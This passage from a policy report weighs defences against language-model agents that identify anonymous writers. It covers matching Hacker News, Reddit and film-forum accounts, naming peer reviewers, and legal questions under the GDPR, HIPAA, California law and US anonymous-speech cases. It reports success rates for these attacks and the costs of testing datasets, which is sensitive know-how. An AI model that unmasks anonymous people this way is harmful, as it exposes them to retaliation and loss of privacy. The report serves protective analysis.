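Websites have some control over the material that makes matching possible. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast programs can retrieve users' data, detecting scraping (automated copying of pages in bulk) and restricting bulk exports. They did not test these measures, but their results give some idea of what the measures could achieve.

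In their main experiment, an attacker searched 89,000 Hacker News accounts for people whose LinkedIn profiles they already had, and found 55% of them at 90% precision in the analysis of pool size. Suppose access limits meant that the attacker could collect only 10,000 accounts, chosen at random. The pool would then include the right account for only 11% of the people sought. Recall in a pool of that size was 63%, so the attacker would find at most 7% of the people:

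$$\frac{10{,}000}{89{,}000} \times 0.632 \approx 0.07$$

Precision would fall too, because most people would have no match in the pool. But a real attacker would not choose accounts at random. An attacker who knew their target was a database engineer could collect only accounts that discussed databases.

Access limits are much weaker protection against someone who starts with one anonymous account, since reading a single user's posts looks like ordinary browsing. They also don't affect copies that people have already made. Lermen and colleagues took their split Reddit histories from public archives of comments, which would remain available even if Reddit closed its site to scraping.

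Blocking scrapers could also keep new posts out of AI companies' training data. Models are much better at recognising people whose writing appears often in that data, so blocking should give a site's users some protection. Desai and colleagues found this relationship by comparing users, and did not study a site before and after it blocked AI companies.

### Separate names and shorter histories

A forum could give each user a different pseudonym in every community. A reader could then no longer click on a username in a community about depression and find the same person's posts about their home town. This would remove the easiest way to combine facts about someone, but a program might still link the pseudonyms by comparing the content of their posts.

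In the closest thing to a test, Lermen and colleagues matched people across film forums. At 99% precision, they matched 1.2% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 17% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Using separate names therefore protects people best when they discuss different things under each name. The experiment probably underestimates how many people an attacker could match, because it used only the opinions about films in the posts.

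Websites could also hide posts older than a certain age. Research on writing style strongly suggests that this would help, since attribution methods do much better with many comments than with one. But the limit might have to be short. The Reddit histories in the matching experiment contained at least 100 comments on each side, and someone who writes ten comments a month would still have more than that visible if the site hid everything older than a year. Hiding posts would also remove old answers that other people still find useful.

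### Before releasing a dataset

Before publishing a dataset, an organisation can test whether a search agent could identify the people in it, as Lermen and colleagues recommend. If the organisation knows the participants' names, it could run an agent on each record, compare the agent's answers with those names, and then edit or withhold the records of anyone the agent identified. Li and Lermen's team, as outside researchers without the names, could only estimate how many of their identifications in Anthropic's interview transcripts were right.

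Running such a test on all 1,250 of those transcripts would cost only $1,250 to $5,000, at the $1 to $4 per search that Lermen and colleagues paid. Testing only a sample is riskier, because even if an agent identified nobody in a random sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or more than 35 people in the whole collection.

Scientists were identified from the transcripts, which shows that this kind of test can find real problems. A dataset that passes may still become unsafe, because models improve and participants may later publish the projects they described. By then, other people may have copies of the transcripts.

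Controlled access reduces this risk by letting only approved researchers study the data. The ICML experiment is a strict example, since only the former program chair saw the reviews, and he scored the models' answers on his own system. AI companies received the text of each review but no reviewers' names or email addresses, and the team published only overall results. These limits greatly reduce the number of people who could misuse the reviews, but they make the findings harder for other researchers to check.

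Keeping data for less time limits what a thief could steal or a court could order a company to hand over. It may do less to stop a chatbot company from recognising its own customers. Pham and colleagues found that old conversations were less useful than recent ones for matching anonymous prompts to known users, so deleting the oldest records would leave the most useful ones.

### Peer review

Conferences and journals have more control over anonymous reviews than forums have over their posts. They decide what reviewers write, who can read it and whether to publish reviewers' names.

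Desai and colleagues measured the effect of one of these choices, publishing a list of reviewers. ICML's public list raised Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy in identifying reviewers from 55% to 76%. Keeping such a list private would help less if someone could build a similar one from the names on earlier conference papers. Opting out of the list gives a reviewer only partial protection, because a model may still recognise them without it.

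Keeping reviews private protects reviewers from the public but not from the paper's authors, who need to read the criticism and may have the strongest motive to find out who wrote it. Desai and colleagues warn that reviewers could face retaliation from people whose papers they rejected.

A conference could tell reviewers not to cite their own work, but most correct identifications of public reviewers came from reviews without such citations. It could also rewrite all reviews with the same model before sending them to authors. In tests, rewriting prevented many identifications but far from all. Someone would also have to check that the rewriting had not changed the criticism.

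Shorter reviews might also help, since Fable 5.2 was less than half as accurate on short meta-reviews as on ordinary reviews. However, only two people wrote the meta-reviews, and asking for shorter reviews would also give authors less useful advice.

Some journals have reviewers sign their reviews. This avoids promising anonymity that a journal may no longer be able to protect, but it could make junior researchers reluctant to criticise senior ones. Signed reviews also give AI companies labelled examples of each reviewer's writing, which could help future models recognise the same people's anonymous reviews elsewhere.

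## What data protection law requires

Whether a company or website has to take such measures often depends on whether text without a name still counts as personal data. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data but not to text that is anonymous in the legal sense. Where it applies, the organisation that decides why and how to use the text, known as the controller, needs a legal basis for using it and must respect the author's rights.

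### The GDPR test

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, describes how to decide whether someone is identifiable. The controller must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the controller or somebody else. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and technological developments.

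In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if using it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

Automated attacks affect all of these factors. An attempt to identify someone can now cost only a few dollars, and anyone can buy access to a current model, so a controller can no longer assume that identifying the author of a revealing text would take disproportionate effort.

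Some unsigned text is still anonymous. A request to convert ounces to grams contains nothing that could be matched to its writer, and the attacks often fail on people who have published little. Collections in which an attack works on only a few people are harder to classify. At the success rate Lermen and colleagues achieved on film forums, an attacker using the strictest setting would correctly match about 280 of 10,000 users. Recital 26 sets no percentage below which a risk is insignificant. Because the controller can't easily tell which 280 people are exposed, the cautious course is to treat the whole collection as personal data.

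The UK's data protection authority assumes a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but has no specialist skills. Chatbots give such a person abilities that used to require a specialist. The authority assumes a motive even though a controller might argue that a cheap attack can still be unlikely, since few people would pay even a dollar to find out who asked a homework question.

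Whether data counts as personal can also change over time. In *Opinion 4/2007*, the EU's data protection authorities advised anyone planning to keep data for ten years to consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth. AOL's search histories illustrate the risk.

### Pseudonymised comments

The Court of Justice applied the test to written comments in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for their views on compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. Staff gave each comment a random code, kept the names separately and sent 1,104 comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which could not use the codes to look up the names. Several people complained that nobody had told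 them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The Court ruled on 4 September 2025 that personal opinions necessarily relate to the person who holds them. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that the Court also ruled that pseudonymised data is personal data for the organisation that receives it only if that organisation can reasonably identify the people concerned. But a controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the controller itself can identify them when it collects the data, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Board could identify the authors, so it could not avoid this duty by arguing that Deloitte could not.

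The Court added that pseudonymisation must also prevent the recipient from identifying people by other means, such as cross-checking. Free text makes this condition much harder to meet than the Board's separation of codes and names suggests, because a recipient could compare the comments with public writing or search for the facts in them. The case did not depend on that kind of attack. These comments may have been fairly safe from it anyway, since the Board's software found that 20,101 of them were identical to others, and a comment submitted by many people reveals little about any one of them.

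The ruling means that the same text can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A company that holds other writing by the same people, for example, may be able to identify them when an outside contractor can't.

### Whether a trained model is anonymous

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that those authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to qualify, two risks must be insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that ordinary queries could produce such data, even by accident.

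The Board expects developers to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, including how they selected and filtered the training data and how well the model resisted known attacks. The opinion guides national authorities but does not directly bind companies. It is less favourable to developers than the position of Hamburg's privacy authority, which argued in a July 2024 paper that language models store no personal data because they break text into tokens and retain only statistical relationships between them.

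Authorship attribution is a good test of these two positions. When Claude Fable 5.2 names the author of a new text that a user has supplied, the name comes from the model. An association between a name and a person's topics or writing habits is information about that person, and users can obtain it with a single query. A developer could object that the name is public and that the model has only learned which researchers work on which topics, but the association would still be information about them. The risk is hard to call insignificant for people whom a model names reliably. The Board's opinion predates the large tests of this ability, and its list of attacks does not include authorship attribution.

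### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of the Court's approach to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under the proposed wording, which HSF Kramer's *Digital omnibus* quotes in part, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. The proposal would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

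Supporters want the law to focus on real risks. CIPL, an industry-backed privacy think tank, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that too broad a definition uses up compliance resources without protecting people better. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that a test centred on the controller would miss identification by inference and by linking datasets, which is how most of the attacks on anonymous accounts work. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the EU's privacy regulators also opposed the change, arguing that it misstated *EDPS v SRB*.

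Language models make the dispute slightly less important, because almost any organisation can now buy the tools to identify writers. But a company could still claim it was unlikely to use those tools itself, even if it planned to pass the data to someone who might.

The existing definition of personal data remained in force in December 2026. An April draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), dropped the Commission's definition and proposed a new Article 29a. This article would move parts of Recital 26 into the binding text and ask the European Data Protection Board to explain when pseudonymisation prevents identification by others. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and kept the current definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament must still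 adopt its position, and Rudl (2026) expects it to do so in February, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition, according to Tar (2026) in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

### When a guess is personal data

A name that a model attaches to an anonymous text is personal data about the person named. Keller and Heckman (2025) cite a Court of Justice ruling that personal data includes information produced by processing personal data, as well as what an organisation originally collected.

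Data protection law applies even if the model names the wrong person. An employer that records the wrong worker as the author of a leaked memo holds inaccurate personal data about that worker, who can ask for a correction. If the text discusses the author's health, religion or politics, attaching a name to it may also create sensitive data, which the GDPR regulates more strictly.

Under the GDPR, a company that identifies anonymous writers needs a legal basis for processing their data, and it normally has to tell them that it holds the data. Private individuals may have more freedom, because the regulation does not cover purely personal or household activities. Someone who pastes a blog post into a chatbot out of curiosity might be exempt, but would probably lose the exemption by publishing the name online. National laws also make exceptions for journalism.

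### Erasing posts, logs and model weights

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example if the controller no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. The controller can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim or when erasure would interfere with freedom of expression.

When a user deletes an account, some forums remove the username but leave the posts up. The posts are then anonymous only if nobody could reasonably link them to their author. Someone whose old posts mention a town, an employer and an illness has a good argument that removing the username was not enough. If a forum must erase public posts, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request, but it may not know who has copied the posts.

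When a company has removed the account names from its chat logs, Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't require it to collect extra information just to work out whose data it has. A user who wants their conversations erased may therefore have to identify themselves by providing details that let the company find the conversations. The company may also keep logs that it needs for a legal claim, as in the copyright case against OpenAI.

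The right to erasure applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data, so there is nothing to erase from a model that is anonymous under *Opinion 28/2024*. If the model isn't anonymous, a person may have a valid claim that the developer can't reliably carry out without retraining. Blocking the person's name in the model's answers would reduce the harm, but the association would remain in the weights. The Board says authorities can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed training data, or even the model itself, if that is proportionate. An authority is unlikely to find it proportionate to erase a widely used model because of one person's forum posts.

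### De-identification rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. Its best-known de-identification rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identifying data. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to many larger businesses, has its own definition of de-identified data.

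| | HIPAA safe harbor | HIPAA expert determination | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Remove 18 types of identifier, such as names, exact dates and email addresses | A qualified expert finds that the risk of identification is very small | Nobody could reasonably link the information to a person or use it to infer things about them |
| Further condition | No actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone | The expert documents the methods and results | The business publicly promises not to re-identify the data |
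| Contract with recipients | Not required | Not required, though an expert may rely on one | Required, with the same duties |

The safe harbor suits tables better than free text. A doctor's note stripped of every listed identifier could still describe an unusual accident that a local newspaper reported. The list does end with a general category for unique identifying characteristics, such as a patient's job as "current President of State University", an example from federal guidance issued in 2012. But under the same guidance, an organisation does not have "actual knowledge" merely because it has read studies of re-identification methods. A hospital could therefore know that agents can identify people from transcripts and still use the safe harbor, whereas Recital 26 requires controllers to take such technology into account.

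Expert determination is more adaptable because the expert can test the text with a current model and put a time limit on the approval. But the expert considers the risk from expected recipients, and other people may eventually obtain the data.

California's test comes closest to the GDPR's and adds duties that continue after the release. However, the state's definition of personal information excludes much of what people make public themselves, which would include many forum posts. Inferences a business draws from those posts may still count, since California's attorney general wrote in a 2022 opinion that inferences in a consumer's profile can be personal information even if they come from public sources. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which settled by statute part of what *Opinion 28/2024* leaves to individual cases.

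### Court tests for naming an anonymous speaker

American courts have long treated anonymous speech as protected by the First Amendment. Someone who wants to sue an anonymous critic usually asks a court to order a website or internet provider to identify them, and many courts require some proof first.

The leading test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, a 2001 decision by a New Jersey appeals court. The plaintiff must:

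1. try to notify the anonymous speaker and allow time for a response;
2. identify the exact statements at issue;
3. state a valid legal claim;
4. produce enough evidence to support each part of that claim.

The judge then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need to identify the speaker. Dendrite, a software company, failed because it had not shown that the messages about it had caused any harm.

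In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court kept the requirements of notice and evidence but dropped the separate balancing step. It required the plaintiff to present enough evidence to survive summary judgment, except on points the plaintiff could not prove without knowing the speaker's identity. Other courts have required less, including a Virginia court that in 2000 required little more than a good-faith belief that the plaintiff had a case.

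These tests hardly apply to private stylometric identification. They restrict when a court will force somebody to reveal a name, and a plaintiff who gets the name from a language model doesn't need the court's help. Nobody notifies the speaker, and no judge looks at the evidence. The Delaware court worried that plaintiffs would sue only to learn a critic's name and then take revenge outside court, but a capable model could let them identify the critic without suing.

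A plaintiff who sues must prove who wrote the statement, and a model's guess may not be admissible. But lawyers can file a complaint before they have all their evidence if they have reasonable grounds to expect more. They could name the person the model suggested, then demand documents and testimony. Judges could respond by applying a *Dendrite*-style test before letting a plaintiff use the courts to confirm such a guess. That would help protect the person in a lawsuit, but not from an employer who dismisses them without going to court.

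### Bans on re-identification

Legislators could instead prohibit the identification itself. In 2018, the UK made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it. California restricts the re-identification of patient data de-identified under HIPAA. The European Health Data Space Regulation bans approved users of health data from re-identifying the people in it.

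These laws mainly protect datasets from which an organisation has removed names. They probably don't cover a blogger who chose a pseudonym, because no organisation removed the name from that person's writing. A broader ban would have to exempt journalists, literary scholars and people tracing threats. In the United States it would also face a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court has often protected the publication of true, lawfully obtained information.

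A ban on re-identification would also be hard to enforce. Ohm (2010) argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* that it would fail because people can re-identify data in secret. This objection is stronger now that people can run a model on their own computers, but a ban could still deter companies, because employees might report them and their reputations could suffer.

Bans on re-identification can also discourage research that finds weaknesses in de-identification. In 2016, Australia's government proposed a criminal offence of re-identification after researchers showed flaws in the protection of a public health dataset. Critics warned that the bill would punish the people most likely to report such problems, and it never passed. UK law has a defence for researchers who test de-identification and report what they find.

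In the EU, a ban on identifying people could weaken other protections by helping a company argue that its data is anonymous. Under *Breyer*, a means of identification that the law prohibits may not count as reasonably likely to be used. The Commission's draft explanation of its new definition, in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), gave the health data rule as an example of such a prohibition. A legislature could avoid this problem by stating that a ban does not make data anonymous.

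### Duties on those who share and receive data

Gellman (2010), in *The Deidentification Dilemma*, proposed a law to support contracts between organisations that share data. A recipient who signed one would promise not to re-identify anyone and would face civil or criminal penalties for breaking it. This is easier to enforce than a general ban because the organisation sharing the data knows who received it. But the contract wouldn't bind a thief or someone who found a leaked copy, and public web posts come with no such agreement.

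Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016), in *Anonymization and Risk*, suggested regulating data releases much as the law regulates data security. Organisations would have to assess the risks, choose suitable technical protections and control access, and compliance would depend on whether they took reasonable care. This standard allows for imperfect methods and can become stricter as attacks improve. The main objection is that an organisation could follow every required step and still expose people, who might then have no remedy. Regulators would also have to keep revising what counts as reasonable care, perhaps by requiring organisations to run tests with current search agents before they release interviews or chat logs.
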